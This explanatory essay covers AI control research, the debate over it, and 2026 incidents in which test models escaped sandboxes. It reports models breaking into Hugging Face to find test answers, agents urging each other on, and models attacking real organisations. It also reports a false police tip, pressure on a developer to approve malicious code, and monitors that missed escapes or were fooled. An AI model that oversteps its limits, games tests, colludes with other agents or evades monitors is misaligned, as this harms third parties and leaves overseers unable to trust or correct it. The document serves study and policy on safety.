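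A monitor can miss harm or detect it too late. If it reads the logs every ten minutes, it can't stop an agent from deleting a database in a second, but withholding permission to delete can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the event from "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, report that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. Many of these monitors also read the agent's reasoning, which can be misleading. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that when Google penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, the model disclosed fewer of them.

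Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that control includes limiting how a model is used, as well as improving oversight. If a company can't oversee some kind of work well, it can keep its strongest model away from that work or remove some of the model's tools.

### The three approaches compared

| | Boxing | Least privilege | AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed adversary | An AI that may be far more intelligent than its keepers | A faulty or dishonest program or user | A capable model that may be scheming |
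| What is limited | Nearly all contact with the outside | Access that the task does not require | Actions that could lead to a catastrophe |
| Who watches | A gatekeeper | Often nobody, though software checks each request | Other models, and people who review suspicious actions |
| What counts as success | The AI stays inside unless its keepers decide to release it | The job gets done, and any mistake does limited damage | Useful work gets done, and developers catch a scheming model before a catastrophe |

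The same sandbox could be used for boxing, least privilege or AI control, but engineers would judge it differently in each case. To check for least privilege, they compare the agent's permissions with what its task requires. For AI control, they also ask skilled people to work out how a hostile model could cause a catastrophe despite the sandbox.

### Why put a suspect model to work?

Boxing was mainly a way to contain and study an AI, and even an oracle only answered questions. Redwood Research wants useful work from a suspect model because other developers will keep building stronger ones. Containing one dangerous model doesn't make later models less dangerous, but if it can do safety research, its work might.

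Shlegeris and Greenblatt call an AI transformatively useful if it can substantially reduce the risk from its successors, perhaps by making research about 30 times faster. Such an AI could develop alignment methods, find and fix security holes, look for signs of other misaligned systems and help governments enforce agreements.

An AI that could do all this would probably be dangerous without safeguards, since the same planning and programming skills would help it survive and gain influence on its own. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect AIs to become useful in this way before they become impossible to control. They argue that a model would probably need to be far better than any human team at something like hacking or persuasion to defeat careful safeguards, and that most of the useful work doesn't require that level of skill.

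They also argue that developers gain less than one might expect from rushing to a much stronger model. Suppose that people need s years to set up the safeguards, that the remaining research would take R years without AI, and that AI speeds it up k times. The total time is

T = s + R / k.

If a project needs three months of preparation and 30 years of research, it takes 15 months with a model that speeds up the research 30-fold. A stronger model with a 3,000-fold speed-up cuts the research to less than four days, but the preparation still takes three months. The stronger model is 100 times faster at the research but finishes the project only about five times sooner, and it may be much harder to control.

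Whether a restriction is worth having also depends on how much it reduces the model's usefulness. Removing a tool the model never uses doesn't make it less useful, but removing every tool does, and leaves the model confined like a boxed AI. Redwood Research therefore looks for restrictions that make a catastrophe much harder to cause while reducing the model's usefulness as little as possible.

### Testing ability instead of intentions

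The main argument for control is that nobody may be able to verify alignment in time. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence, because a scheming model would also behave well if it thought developers were watching. In 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 2024, Shlegeris and Greenblatt knew of no method that could reveal a model's aims directly, though a future one might.

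AI control researchers propose testing what a model can do. In a control evaluation, a team of people plays a scheming model and looks for ways to cause a catastrophe despite the planned safeguards. The team then trains the real model to carry them out and estimates how likely it would be to succeed. Ordinary tests for dangerous abilities are a special case in which the developers use no safeguards.

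The test is convincing only if the team finds attacks at least as well as the model could. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think the team has several advantages over early models. It can take months, so unlike the captors in Vinge's thought experiment, it has more time to think than the AI does. It also knows how the safeguards work and can try again after a failure, whereas a model that fails may reveal itself.

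A model might also deliberately do badly on an evaluation to hide an ability. Training it on the relevant steps makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would therefore guess that if an evaluation puts a scheming model's chance of causing a catastrophe below 1%, the true chance is 5% to 20%. For a model with a 10% chance of scheming, the overall risk would then be 0.5% to 2%, rather than below 0.1%.

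Redwood Research's *AI Control* argues that limiting what a hostile model could do becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) similarly argues for oversight because alignment is unsolved and recent incidents show that AI systems do not always behave as intended.

The *Risk Report* that Anthropic published in August relies on both alignment and control. It argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that if it existed, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is more confident that its models don't have such misalignment than that it could contain them if they did. Redwood Research expected it to be easier to show that a model could be contained than that it was aligned.

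### Would it hold a stronger model?

Redwood Research concedes that control will eventually fail. People and trusted models have to judge the untrusted model's work, and they can't do this if the work is too far beyond their understanding. If a team of engineers couldn't understand some code after months of study, their approval would be weak evidence that the code is safe. A superhumanly persuasive model might also win over the reviewers, as Yudkowsky feared a boxed AI would win over its gatekeeper.

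Control is therefore a way to use the models that come before that point. Shlegeris and Greenblatt warn that a developer working as fast as possible might go from a useful model to an uncontrollable one in less than a year. They hope that the leading developers will be one to three years ahead of the rest and will use that lead to work on safety. Their plan requires developers to hold back from building the uncontrollable model, which control cannot make them do.

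Some of the essay's assumptions already look weaker. It assumed that models do little reasoning beyond what they write down, and that the trusted model is clearly too weak to scheme. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. monika_j and Hobbhahn report that developers now often build monitors from their own internal models, and they want independent evaluators to check whether those monitors deserve trust. A monitor as capable as the agent can understand more of the agent's work than a weaker monitor can, but it might also be scheming.

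### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argues that control addresses the wrong danger. Wentworth accepts that the first transformative AIs might scheme, and considers 2–20% a sensible estimate of the chance that they scheme successfully. But he thinks most of the risk comes from later, far stronger systems, which the early ones are supposed to make safe.

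In the disaster that Wentworth considers typical, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", work that looks good but is wrong. The company's researchers have little experience with the problem and can't test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking their lives. They accept the answer, and the company builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. The early AI was wrong but not scheming, so a test for scheming would not have prevented the disaster.

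Shlegeris replied that these limitations are real but don't show that control deserves less than about 20% of safety research. An early AI that escaped or sabotaged research would make everything else harder, so preventing this seems valuable under many assumptions. He added that control includes getting good research out of a model that is trying to sabotage it. He also wants people to study how to check an honest model's research, which is a separate problem.

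The disagreement is therefore about priorities. If the total risk were 30% and scheming by early AIs made up 3 percentage points of it, perfect control would still leave 27%. If scheming made up 15 points, control would be among the most valuable things to work on. About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he expects early scheming to be unlikely or easy to fix, that Shlegeris expects the opposite, and that they had not debated the point.

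Another objection, from a commenter on Wentworth's essay, is that if control makes suspect models productive, companies may use them to build superintelligence faster as well as to make it safe. Shlegeris answered that this applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. Another commenter pointed out that control speeds up dangerous research only if a scheming model would otherwise have sabotaged it. It is unclear whether such a model would rather sabotage safety research, since a future superintelligence might threaten the model too.

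### What control costs

Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed the cost of monitoring in the AXRP podcast interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024). Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions for $100, and a cheaper model reads all of them for $10. If that model flags 1% of the actions and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends three minutes on each, the review adds another $30. Most of the extra cost is human time, so a monitor that raises twice as many false alarms could be more expensive overall than one that costs twice as much to run.

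Control also takes preparation, and the essay says companies would have to make it a core priority. A company that spends three months on safeguards may lose ground to one that doesn't, and Vinge expected this pressure to defeat rules for AI. Redwood Research replies that control needs no scientific breakthrough, and that companies could agree on standards for control evaluations more easily than on standards for other evidence of safety. That would make a shared commitment easier to write, but it wouldn't ensure that companies kept it.

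### Could control wrong the model?

AXRP's host also asked Shlegeris and Greenblatt whether AI control is evil. The question is harder to dismiss for a scheming model than for a payroll program, because control researchers assume the model may have aims of its own. If it also has interests that matter morally, developers who confine it, make it work and retrain it when it resists may be wronging it. In a scenario from the 2024 essay, developers also feed a model false information and stage many fake opportunities for it to misbehave.

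Comparing models to bank employees, who also work under surveillance and with limited access, is a weak defense of these restrictions because the employees agreed to the job, receive wages and can leave. A stronger defense is that a model can pursue aims without being able to suffer, and that many restrictions would be mild even if it could. It is hard to see how an agent suffers from not having a payment password. Deception and forced retraining are more troubling, and uncertainty about whether a model has interests is a reason to use both sparingly.

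Developers could also try to cooperate with a model whose aims differ from theirs. In 2025 Redwood Research published essays about being honest with AIs and cooperating with unaligned ones. A developer might offer a model something it wants in return for revealing its real aims. But a model that has learned to expect fake situations would have little reason to believe the offer. To bargain with their models, developers may therefore have to give up some of the deception that helps control them.

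## Did the sealed environments used to test AI hold in 2026?

The sandboxes around customers' agents have openings for the files and services the agents need. Sealed environments are now used mainly in laboratories, where developers test models before release. Testers switch off some of the safeguards to learn how much harm a model could do, because they learn little about whether it could attack a real target if it refuses to attack a practice one. The isolation then has to prevent the harm that those safeguards would normally stop.

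Testers also want realistic environments, because a model may do worse on a crude imitation of a company's network than on a real one, leading the developer to underestimate the danger. But realistic tests need working software, plausible targets and sometimes a connection to the outside, which all make isolation harder. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organisations' systems during such tests.

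### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and had left out the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests also lacked the instructions and automatic reviewers that restrain its products. OpenAI had software to monitor models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests.

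The models got out of the isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its models' role on 21 July. The models had obtained credentials, a limited amount of private data and four private code repositories. They had also used strangers' accounts on four other services and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face found no sign that its public models had changed, and OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

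OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that it could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

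OpenAI responded by stopping the tests, locking away the research model and ending its training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is given tools in a test or reinforcement-learning run, its written reasoning must be monitored. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

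The case is relevant to the principle of independent layers, which Turchin borrowed from nuclear safety. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust. The product safeguards were off and the reasoning monitors were not running, so too much depended on the isolation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is a little generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident.

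### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a practice network. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products were off.

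Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in another test by the same partner. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

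The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that, in a similar case, one of Meta's models broke into a real company with the same name as its fictitious target, and that Meta said Irregular had wrongly allowed internet access.

These cases violated the principle of refusal by default, because the models had internet access that nobody had decided to give them. Telling Claude that it had no connection did not block its access. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block the internet by default and check the block before every evaluation.

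Anthropic also monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reviewing a sample can reveal common faults, but it is a poor way to find a rare break-in. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the transcripts, they would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including even one of the six.

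### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers a different set of cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to the US government, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

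Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from 18 July. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic called the overall impact of these cases minimal.

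The principle here is complete mediation, under which the system checks every action. A checkpoint that examined each action could have let Claude read the live pages it needed for this task and stopped it from sending a form to the police. WebGPT had a simpler safeguard in 2021, since none of its ten commands could fill in a form. Anthropic chose a broader remedy and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That prevents false tips during tests, but also rules out any internal test that needs the live web.

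### Were the models rogue?

Newspapers called OpenAI's models rogue, but experts disagreed about the word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks the models did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, accepts "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, even if the models had no malicious goals. He says hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the test. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier compares the models to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. He expects this to keep happening because nobody can state a goal completely in words.

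Some of the evidence supports Woodward. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. The agents that caused the trouble were mostly stuck on problems that may have had no solution, and they kept looking for other ways to get the answer.

Their later behaviour is harder to explain as obedience. Most already had the correct answer but thought the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so they continued attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped investigate. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the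 surveillance footage and try to swap it.

Some agents also set aside their own tasks to gather access that might help the group. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others read the same messages and refused to take part because the activity was unethical.

Hobbhahn's description therefore fits OpenAI's case better than Woodward's does. The refusals show that the models could recognise the limits of the task, and many went past them anyway. But the agents were mainly trying to pass a test. In its own incidents, Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts to coordinate or hide evidence. A model can do some of the damage that AI control researchers try to prevent without scheming in their sense of the word.

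### Security or alignment?

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown individual results from the same run without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue and had been reckless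 about the consequences.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. In the original run, the research model stopped by itself after realising its target was real, which gave Anthropic some optimism in July. But it carried on in most of the later reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

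Many outside experts blamed poor security. Helen Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the companies were moving too fast to do things well. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security specialists were surprised the companies lacked the controls to see the escapes as they happened. Cotra thinks concentrating on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because in six months agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes.

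The two companies' cases support different answers. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so ordinary security would have been enough. OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox that was meant to isolate them and that the company had tested, so Cotra's warning applies more strongly to OpenAI's case. However, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Engineers can therefore change some of this behaviour without retraining the model.

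A fault in the model can also weaken the security around it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Yudkowsky had expected a boxed AI to persuade a human gatekeeper. Here the monitor was a program, and Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to evade it. Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier never receives the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

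The investigation of OpenAI's models had a related weakness. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. They don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm that.

### More isolation or more realism?

After the incidents, security specialists disagreed about whether to seal cyber tests more tightly or give them controlled access to the real internet. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) that a test has to resemble the actual threat as closely as possible to measure what a model can do. Irregular has an interest in this argument, since its own mistakes left earlier tests connected to the internet. Joshua Saxe,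 who previously worked on AI security at Meta, thinks OpenAI should have found a way to air-gap its tests, or physically disconnect them from every outside network.

Controlled access has risks. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cyber test, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off. The model created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code. The developer refused, but had not agreed to take part in a test, and another developer might have approved the code.

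Even in an isolated test, a convincing simulation can confuse the model. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. The more convincing developers make practice worlds, the more reason a model may have to mistake the real world for one. Chalmers wanted to keep signs of the designers out of a simulated world so that an AI would not learn it was confined, but when a cyber test has a faulty seal, it is safer if the model can tell where the test ends.

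Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and state limits as instructions. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" but somebody has left a connection open, the statement is false and may lead the model to treat whatever it finds as simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply. Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when they are stuck.

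Anthropic's new rules favour isolation but allow some tests to use the internet if the company and the outside tester decide that they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its assigned scope. OpenAI bars high-risk work from the internet but may let it use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Stored pages make tests somewhat realistic without letting a model act on live websites. However, they can't show how a model would behave towards a real person who answers its messages, which is what went wrong in the British test.

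### Recreating the incidents

Developers can also test whether a model breaks out of its sandbox when tempted. Anthropic later simulated parts of its own summer incidents and of OpenAI's. One exercise could not be solved using only the permitted targets, and other tasks could be completed only by probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 was more prone than any other model tested to attack outside targets or leave its sandbox.

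In the exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models therefore seem less inclined to exceed a test's limits, but 30% is still high for a company that runs thousands of tests. The results also do not show that a well-built sandbox would hold, because they measure only how willing a model is to leave it.

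When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident itself, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The exercise therefore can't show whether they would have stopped if the targets had been real.

### Keeping a model from the public

The strictest way to limit access to a model is not to release it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld it from the general public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August over similar concerns. By September both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

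Withholding a powerful hacking model from most customers applies least privilege, since a company that repairs critical software may need the model and most people do not. But it doesn't limit what the model can reach inside the developer's own network. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then went further than the researcher had asked. OpenAI's research model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, although no customer had ever used it.

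Schneier considers such limits futile. He argues that American companies lead by only a few months, and that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has released a model of similar ability that anyone can download and run without restrictions. Limits can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the intrusion because both companies restricted work on cybersecurity, so it used a Chinese model instead. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users.

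A lead of a few months still helps if defenders get the model first and use the time to fix their software. Schneier's example is therefore a stronger argument against a badly chosen list of trusted users than against having a list.

### Does the law reach internal tests?

California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to notify the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. KQED reports that this requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the intrusion under this law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, still considers it strong but says the work isn't finished.

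The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* argues that almost no laws are designed to detect what happens inside AI labs during testing. A regulator that approved each model before release would step in too late, because developers already run their most capable and least restricted models internally. The foundation recommends continuous expert oversight of the developers.

Ordinary law may still apply once a model enters somebody else's computer. In August, 15 Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies, and told it to keep its records. But such laws apply only after a break-in and do not require developers to isolate their tests.

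European law may reach further, because Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web noted in August that regulators would have to decide whether these incidents qualified. In October it reported that some lawyers argued a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

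A duty to report also depends on the developer noticing the incident. Anthropic's first known case dates from January, but the company did not find it until August. Even a rule that incidents be reported within 15 days of discovery would not have required a report during those seven months.
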